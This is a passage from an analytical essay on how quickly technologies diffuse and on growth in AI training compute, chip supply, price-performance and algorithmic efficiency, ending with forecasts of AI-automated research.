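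The larger gains came from rearranging the work. Without shafts, managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them. Cranes could travel overhead, and buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer had to carry the shafts. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarized reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify and were pleased with the result, so their gains were probably larger than average.

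David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that most factories waited because it didn't pay to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. Many owners added motors to what they had. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914, as large power stations and regional networks replaced small local plants. In the 1920s, conditions for investment were good, and firms built new factories designed for unit drive, often on a single floor.

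Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital rose more in industries that had electrified further.

Expensive labour also gave firms a reason to reorganize, separate from electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than they had been ten years earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to electricity and expensive labour together, but their evidence can't show how much each contributed.

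The productivity surge came late in the adoption of motors. By 1919 motors already made up more than half of factory power capacity, and in the 1920s their share grew by only 4% a year. It had grown fastest in the 1890s, when productivity was barely rising. Motors that turned old shafts are included in the share along with motors built into machines, so it doesn't show which factories had reorganized.

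### How long inventions take to reach other countries

The American records cover a country that adopted most inventions early. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country.

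Few countries have records of who first used what, so they inferred the date from the shape of the growth curve. They measured how much of a technology a country used, such as tonnes of shipping or kilowatt-hours of electricity, instead of the share of people using it. In simplified form, their model is

log of use = country's level + effect of income + common trend × t + c × ln(t − T)

where t is the year, T is the year of adoption and c is a constant. The last term makes use grow quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Its contribution to growth is c / (t − T), so it is five times as large ten years after adoption as it is 50 years after. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated the common trend and c from US data, then looked for the value of T that best fitted each of the other countries.

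By this measure, steam and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

For almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method implausibly dated adoption to more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results. The method also assumes that the US pattern holds everywhere. It fitted worst for telegrams and rail passengers, whose numbers eventually fell in the United States, and it can't account for Japan's merchant fleet, which the Second World War almost completely destroyed.

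In the 836 usable cases, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45 years. Later inventions had shorter lags, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was much the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

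Adoption lags can't keep shrinking indefinitely, as Comin and Hobijn point out, since a lag can't fall below zero. Part of the decline may also come from the data. In 2003, researchers could observe a lag of at most 30 years for a technology invented in 1973, but one of well over a century for railways.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with some data up to 2023, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 51 years for the telephone, 49 for electricity, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. For solar power it was 56 years, so not every recent invention has spread quickly.

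### Depth of use

A country can adopt a technology early and still use little of it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, distinguished when a country adopts a technology from how much it uses it by comparing the timing and height of each country's growth curve. A late start shifts the curve to the right, while low use shifts it down even after adjusting for the country's income.

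Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Adoption lags shortened more in poor countries than in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they used a technology was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. In their model, these two trends together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000, with differences in intensity contributing most in the twentieth century.

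This is compatible with an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which reports that countries converge in their use of a typical technology by about 4% a year. That figure describes one technology over time, while Comin and Mestieri compare newer technologies with older ones. The gap between countries in telephone use can narrow every year even if the gap in computer use is larger than the telephone gap ever was. *Five Facts* also finds that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once depth of use is included, so a count of users that has levelled off is a poor guide to whether total use has.

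The most recent inventions may be an exception to the widening gap. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use third-generation (3G) mobile networks 98% as intensively as advanced economies, and fourth-generation (4G) networks 135% as intensively. But these network estimates are based on how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. For mobile phones, the estimate is 43%.

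## The computing power used for AI

All the main measures of AI computing power are growing much faster than ten percent a year. The slowest-growing, computing power per dollar, has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. The computation used to train a leading language model has grown by about 400% a year. Money, electricity, the supply of chips and the time it takes to build data centres limit computing power, but it has no ceiling at 100%, unlike the share of homes with a telephone.

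### Training compute since 2010

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. According to *Trends in AI*, which the nonprofit research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The table gives the group's main estimates.

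| Measure | Period | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 4 to 6 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | None given |
| Total computing capacity | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | None given |
| Capacity for running AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | None given |
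| Computing power per dollar | 2023 to 2025 | 1.49-fold | 1.36 to 1.66 |

Epoch AI estimates how much computation went into training each model and fits a straight line to the logarithms of those estimates. The range of 4- to 6-fold growth per year widens over five years to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold.

Training compute rose less between the largest individual models than along the trend line. GPT-3, the largest model as of May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much. The trend line follows the five largest models at each date, and GPT-3 seems to have been well above it.

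The longer series covers notable models, meaning those that were widely cited or used, set a record or mattered historically. Growth of 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to 2024 compounds to an increase of several hundred million-fold. The number of transistors in a leading processor grew by a smaller factor over 55 years.

Epoch AI finds that growth in training compute among the ten largest models at any time slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Researchers may have been using only a small part of the computing power already available to them, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and its figures depend on which models it counts. Adding two unusual game-playing systems from 2017 lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold. Training compute for language models grew much faster, 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and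 2024, but much of that was catching up with the largest models of other kinds. After they caught up around 2020, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year.

Epoch AI also checked whether its trend could have predicted later models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4- to 5-fold a year gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test, since the data behind the trend include GPT-4. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have seen growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Those rates give a range of 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes GPT-4 but spans more than a factor of eight after less than three years.

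### Chips sold and chips in existence

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100s after the release of ChatGPT. It infers the number of chips from companies' revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Because chips differ greatly in speed, it converts them all into equivalents of the H100, the AI processor that most developers were buying in 2023 and 2024. Its earlier estimate, 3.3-fold a year since 2022 with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, averages over the boom and part of the slower period.

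Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also reflect a pause between two generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin processors by the end of July 2026.

Yearly sales of AI chips and the total stock grow at similar rates, unlike in solar power in 2025, because when yearly sales grow 2.5-fold, the latest year accounts for 60% of everything ever sold. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, a report by The Decoder, gives the total in January 2026 as more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This figure counts chips sold, including some that did not yet have a data centre to house them.

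A chip's rated speed doesn't fully reflect how much useful work it does. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the sales data with an index of how well each chip runs AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Capacity for agent work rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while nominal computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of nominal capacity could do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. One year is too short to establish a trend.

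### What a dollar buys

To measure price-performance, Epoch AI divides the total computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. Popular chips therefore count for more than rare ones. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so switching to shorter, less precise numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured computing power.

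The average growth of 49% a year covers a slow period and a fast one. Epoch AI finds that price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters with one such change are a poor basis for a ten-year forecast, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. It is therefore 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on a wider range of hardware, is 35% a year.

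Two features of the data could distort the result. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. The speeds are also theoretical maximums from specification sheets, and real programs run slower.

### More chips, longer runs, better chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimates how much each of these three factors has grown since 2018, based on the ten largest models at each date.

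| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

The shares use logarithms because the three factors multiply. Multiplying the factors gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Developers may also have got slightly more computing out of each chip, but only 22 models have figures for this.

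Training runs can't keep getting longer. A developer who wants the best possible model on a certain date can start early with the chips and methods of the day, or start later with better ones. In a simplified version of the argument, a day of training becomes more productive at a continuous rate g the longer the developer waits to start. A run of length T that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to

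T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. If methods improve 3-fold a year and chips give 35% more computing power per dollar, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

That is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range of 6 to 14 months. The length of training runs for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025, which has already passed, to September 2029.

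If training runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5-fold a year would drop to about 3.6-fold. The figures for chip numbers and chip speed imply an even lower rate of 2.4-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that this is close to its estimate of growth in the total stock of Nvidia computing power, 2.3-fold a year. The computing power in the largest training runs can grow faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it, and that share is limited.

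### Two calculations

Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, an illustrative run that costs $1 billion now would cost $3.5 billion in a year, $43 billion in three years and about $525 billion in five. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A single $525 billion run would cost 13 times as much as a full year of spending at that level. In seven years, a run would cost $6.4 trillion. If a run costs a tenth as much today, it would reach these figures less than two years later. The growth rate therefore has to fall, whatever the true cost of a run is today.

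The other calculation assumes that spending stops growing. If companies spend the same amount on AI chips every year and price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the chips they buy each year will provide about 54 times as much computing power after a decade (1.49¹⁰). If price-performance improved by ten percent a year, they would provide 2.6 times as much. The result is very sensitive to the rate. The ends of Epoch AI's range, 36% and 66%, give 22-fold and 159-fold increases. Its older estimate of 35% gives a 20-fold increase, still nearly eight times the result at ten percent.

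A freeze might itself slow the improvement. Chipmakers fund research from sales, and if revenue were flat, they could hardly keep expanding that research by about 7% a year, as they did to sustain the growth in transistors.

### The limits in late 2026

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which is roughly 60% a year. Their operating cash flow has grown more slowly.

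AI developers' spending on computing has grown even faster. Anthropic's has risen about 4-fold a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Long-term spending commitments make the next few years of construction more certain, but they leave developers with large bills if revenue falls short. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 made it more expensive to raise money by selling stock. The effect on construction may be small if share prices recover, and projects that companies have already paid for will probably go ahead even if they don't.

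Electricity limits the growth of computing power, and better chips can ease that limit but not remove it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew around 4-fold a year. More efficient hardware therefore raised computing power per watt by about a third each year. If efficiency keeps improving at that pace and total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, power use has to grow almost 1.9-fold a year.

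The Decoder reports that the AI chips sold by January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts (GW) of power. If that total grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach about 125 GW in January 2030 and 235 GW a year later, which is half the average electricity use of the United States. The increase in that final year, 110 GW, would be almost ten times as much as the country added for all purposes in 2025. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 GW. At the same price, 110 GW would cost about $3.5 trillion.

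This calculation covers the whole world, which can add electricity much faster than the United States alone. Companies can also build their own power plants. Even so, 2.5-fold annual growth looks very hard to sustain through 2030 unless chips become more efficient much faster than they have so far.

The supply of AI chips is still rising quickly. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into a single unit, rather than production of the processors themselves. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* cites Morgan Stanley estimates that packaging plants could handle 117,000 silicon wafers in 2023, 370,000 in 2024, 670,000 in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. Growth therefore slows from more than 200% to 81% and then 49%, even though capacity increases by more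 wafers each year. Growth in US electricity use slowed in the same way as its base grew.

Newer chips do more calculations per wafer, so computing power can grow much faster than the number of wafers. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI processors, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of those shipments doubled. One quarter at one company is weak evidence about the whole market, but it gives no sign that supply has reached a limit. However, most AI chips come from a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2026), so one disruption there could halt growth abruptly.

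A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started on most of the sites that will open by the end of 2028. This makes the near future easier to predict. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site doubled every seven months from August 2024 to mid-2026, or grew 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the trend continued for another 14 months, the record would reach 6 million in January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.3-fold. Developers could get around this limit by spreading a training run over several sites.

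### Will growth last until 2030?

Epoch AI's dashboard describes the trends in training compute, cost and power as apparently "set to continue through 2030". Demand supports this view, because companies that can't get enough computing power have a reason to pay for more. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

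The leading developers can also expand by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they start with a combined 25%, and their computing power grows 4-fold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, their share rises 1.6-fold a year and reaches 100% in about three years. In practice their share would have to stop rising sooner, since other companies need chips too. After that, the three developers could expand only as fast as the total.

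The case for an earlier slowdown is that several sources of growth are running out at about the same time. Training runs will probably reach their best length around 2027. The leading developers' share of computing power can rise for perhaps two or three more years. Spending at the biggest cloud companies has been growing faster than the cash their businesses bring in, and the largest planned sites fall short of the old trend. Growth would slow even more sharply if AI also disappointed its users, because investors would have less reason to pay for the next round of data centres.

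On this evidence, training compute is unlikely to keep growing 5-fold a year until 2030. The dashboard's forecast would require training costs to keep rising 3.5-fold a year, or about 150-fold over four years. Growth of 2- to 3-fold a year for the next two years seems much more plausible, since companies are already building much of the capacity. After 2028 the range of plausible growth rates is wide because growth depends on financing decisions that nobody has made yet. Solar power beat cautious forecasts for two decades, but doing so never required installations to grow 2.5-fold a year for long.

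### What it would take to fall to ten percent

The computing power that companies buy in a year equals their spending multiplied by what each dollar buys. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, spending would have to fall by 26% a year for purchases to grow by only ten percent, because 0.74 × 1.49 is 1.10. After five years, companies would be spending 22% of what they spend now. An investment crash could produce one or two such years, but a decade of them would mean that the industry had largely given up on AI.

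Ten percent growth could also come about without a crash, if spending stayed flat and growth in price-performance slowed to ten percent a year. Growth in the speed of a single program has slowed that sharply before. AI work is easier to split among cores, but it still depends on cheaper transistors and lower power use, which have both become harder to achieve. A mixture is more likely than either extreme. For example, if spending grew by 3% a year, in line with a healthy economy, and price-performance by 7%, purchases of computing power would grow by about ten percent.

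Growth in the total computing power in existence would take longer to slow. Suppose that the computing power sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stays constant. At today's rate of improvement, spending would then fall by a third every year. The latest year's sales make up 60% of the total, so the total still grows by 60% in the following year. If no chip is ever scrapped, growth stays above ten percent for nine years. If every chip lasts six years, the total grows by 60%, 37%, 26%, 18% and 11% in the first five years and then stops growing, because new chips only replace old ones.

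## Better methods: how fast AI training becomes more efficient

If the computing power used for AI stopped growing, developers could still improve their models by finding better ways to train them. Estimates of this algorithmic progress run from about 1.6-fold to nearly 60-fold a year, all far above ten percent. But part of the measured gain depends on growth in computing power, and in one study the rest is only about 9% a year.

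### How researchers estimate it

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It includes better training data as well as better algorithms, because most methods can't separate the two. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. For each model they had the date, the size, the amount of training text and the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In simplified form, their preferred formula is

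loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. The researchers fitted the other letters to the data. A larger model or more text lowers the loss. The loss also falls over time, because each parameter becomes more effective at rate a and each piece of text at rate b. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

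Suppose that efficiency triples every year, with equal gains from parameters and data. A developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A year later, each parameter and each token is 1.73 times as effective (the square root of 3). The developer can then reach the same loss with 5.8 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, which takes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third as much. After two years it takes a ninth. If efficiency grew by ten percent a year instead, the same result would take 83% of the original compute after two years.

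Ho and colleagues found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a 95% range of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. Their method assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the formula can't reliably separate the effects of compute and methods. The researchers also warn against long extrapolations. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they haven't directly observed a gain even half that large in their data.

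### Why the estimates differ so much

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability score and estimated efficiency gains of about 6-fold a year. Another analysis, of models from 2023 to 2025, tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several scores. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was nearly 60-fold.

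In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices instead, and found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open models, where changes in profit margins should matter less, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about 3-fold a year, which is similar to the 2024 estimate but measures efficiency in running models rather than training them.

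| Estimate | Data | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Formula for loss, compute and date | 2.7-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | Price fall at fixed performance, minus hardware | About 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores | Formula for score, compute and date | 6-fold |
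| Analysis of 2023–2025 models | Combined test scores | Least compute to reach each score | 16-fold (median) to nearly 60-fold |

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a known capability, which is easier than reaching a new one. Once one company has built a model, others know it can be done and can train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, on which DistilBERT depended.

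A 16-fold fall in the cost of matching last year's best model therefore doesn't mean the next record will take a sixteenth of the compute. *The Price of Progress* also finds that running the leading models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, even as older levels of performance became cheaper. Some recent models also use more computation for each answer. These models look efficient if a study counts only training compute.

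Estimates of efficiency gains at a single score level can be absurd because they rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. That pace would be a gain of more than 200 million-fold over a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows the same problem in image recognition. The compute needed to label 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, or about 2.9-fold a year. The compute needed to label 88% correctly halved every three weeks, which would be about 250,000-fold a year.

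Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods suggest it. His best guess for all stages of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments can show which improvements produced the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed newer features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the model's basic design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

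Two changes mattered far more, and their benefit grew with the size of the training run. One was the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It replaced an older design, the LSTM, and nearly all language models now use it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction. The other change was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing extra compute equally between a larger model and more text. At the same scale, it reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold.

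All the other changes in the study combined made training 2.6 times more efficient. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For tiny training runs, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from a decade of Moore's law.

A simple formula shows how this can look like steady invention. If the Transformer follows a steeper curve than the LSTM, the factor by which it saves compute is

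saving = k × C^s

where C is the compute of the run, and k and s are constants. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the saving grows by 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which makes s about 0.35. Nobody has to invent anything during that time. Developers only have to train larger Transformers. Measured against an earlier Transformer instead of an LSTM, the same models would show no algorithmic progress at all.

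The large savings are extrapolations, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the estimates for 2023 apply to runs more than 100,000 times as large. The study also stops at 2023 and excludes later training methods. Ho points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Gains counted twice

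Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the popular estimates mix several things. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and correctly chosen settings, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. Other gains come from tuning software to particular hardware, and these are limited because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

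Tuning is also easy to count twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but the larger system is harder to coordinate, so the share of each chip's capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40% before engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company counts that repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the twofold increase in chips, it gets a threefold improvement, although its useful computation has only doubled.

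Byrnes checks the argument against nanochat, a recent project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes's rough breakdown is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from better data. By this estimate, the improvement excluding hardware was 1.9-fold a year, and learning algorithms alone contributed 26% a year. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, chose the factors so that they multiply to 600, so the breakdown shows only that the argument can fit this case.

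An experiment supports the emphasis on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency by 51% a year, newer model designs by 24%, and both together by 57%. Small models probably benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones do, and many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. The split between data and design could therefore be quite different for frontier models.

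### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

In Ho and colleagues' formula, efficiency depends on the date and not on the size of the training run, so it would keep rising 2.7-fold a year even if training compute stayed constant. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that efficiency gains would slow sharply. With constant compute, the saving from the two scale-dependent changes would stop growing, leaving only the other changes, which raised efficiency 2.6-fold in 11 years, or 9% a year. If training compute doubled every year instead of growing 4.1-fold, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by 27% a year instead of 63%.

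If Byrnes is right, improvements to the core algorithm might continue at up to 30% a year, but tuning would reach its limit. Distillation would let small models keep catching up with the leading models, but once they had caught up, it would yield little until someone trained a better one. Better filtering has limits too, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same stock of web pages.

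This makes ten percent a year realistic for training efficiency, though not the most likely outcome. Developers are still finding gains in data and in the later stages of training, which the experiments barely cover. If compute stops growing, a slowdown to between 30% and 100% a year seems more plausible, at least for the first few years.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Some improvements can be made only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Later improvements take more work, as in chipmaking, where steady growth required ever more researchers.

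AI developers have also been hiring quickly. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Tadepalli cites. To compare progress with effort, Tadepalli divides one growth rate by the other, using logarithms:

r = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

The central estimates are 0.92 for efficiency (2.5-fold a year) and 0.86 for research effort (2.4-fold), so r, the ratio of the two, is 1.07. In this model, if people did all the research and their number grew by 10% a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 11% a year. If their number stayed fixed, efficiency growth would keep slowing down.

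Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Some methods work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Others, like the Transformer, show most of their value only at large scale, so limits on compute could keep developers from discovering them as well as using them.

The historical evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues found no slowdown up to 2023, but their data could detect only large changes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a study of algorithms of all kinds, which found that on very large problems, close to half of the types had hardly improved in several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. AI is in the fastest group, which makes its past rate a risky guide to the next ten years.

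### AI systems doing the research

Progress could speed up if AI systems took over the research. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a feedback loop in which more efficient software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and these researchers make the software still more efficient. For progress to speed up, the loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

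The outcome depends on r, which here is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the supply of AI researchers, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this into a simulation. It begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency takes the time of the previous one multiplied by

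2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or if a shortage of compute makes extra researchers less useful. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at the start, with a median of 8.

If efficiency doubles every 7.6 months today (3-fold a year), an eightfold speed-up cuts that to about one month. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 6% less time than the one before, and a 1,000-fold gain takes about eight months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 9% longer than the one before, and the same gain takes 15 months. So even a loop that is slowing down could produce a burst of progress if it started fast enough.

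An r above 1 would lead to infinite efficiency in a finite time, so the simulation sets a ceiling of between a million and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the ceiling in particular is largely guesswork.

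### Objections to the feedback loop

The estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that they may therefore credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which would make r too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise calls for measurements at several scales. Ho also corrects in the other direction, because Forethought's estimates assume slower software progress than he now thinks likely. On balance, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still sees a roughly 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

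Forethought recognized that fixed computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new model could slow the loop, but argued that better software would also reduce the computing power and time that experiments and training runs need. That helps with experiments that developers can shrink, but less so if the most valuable methods can be identified only in very large runs.

The tasks that AI can't do may become another bottleneck. If AI did 90% of research tasks instantly and people still had to do the rest, research could become at most ten times as fast, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law for computer chips. In the central case, Tadepalli assumes that laboratories can partly make up for scarce human work by doing more of what AI does well, which raises the limit to about 370 times. For the loop to sustain itself, AI must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough and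 become efficient enough at the tasks it already does. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. Tadepalli says the 49% is not a probability, and the model leaves out compute for experiments.

In July 2026, Phil Trammell raised a further objection in a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Millions of AI researchers may not achieve much more than thousands if nobody can divide up the work and combine the results. A shortage of training data could also be a problem, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

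### How much research AI already does

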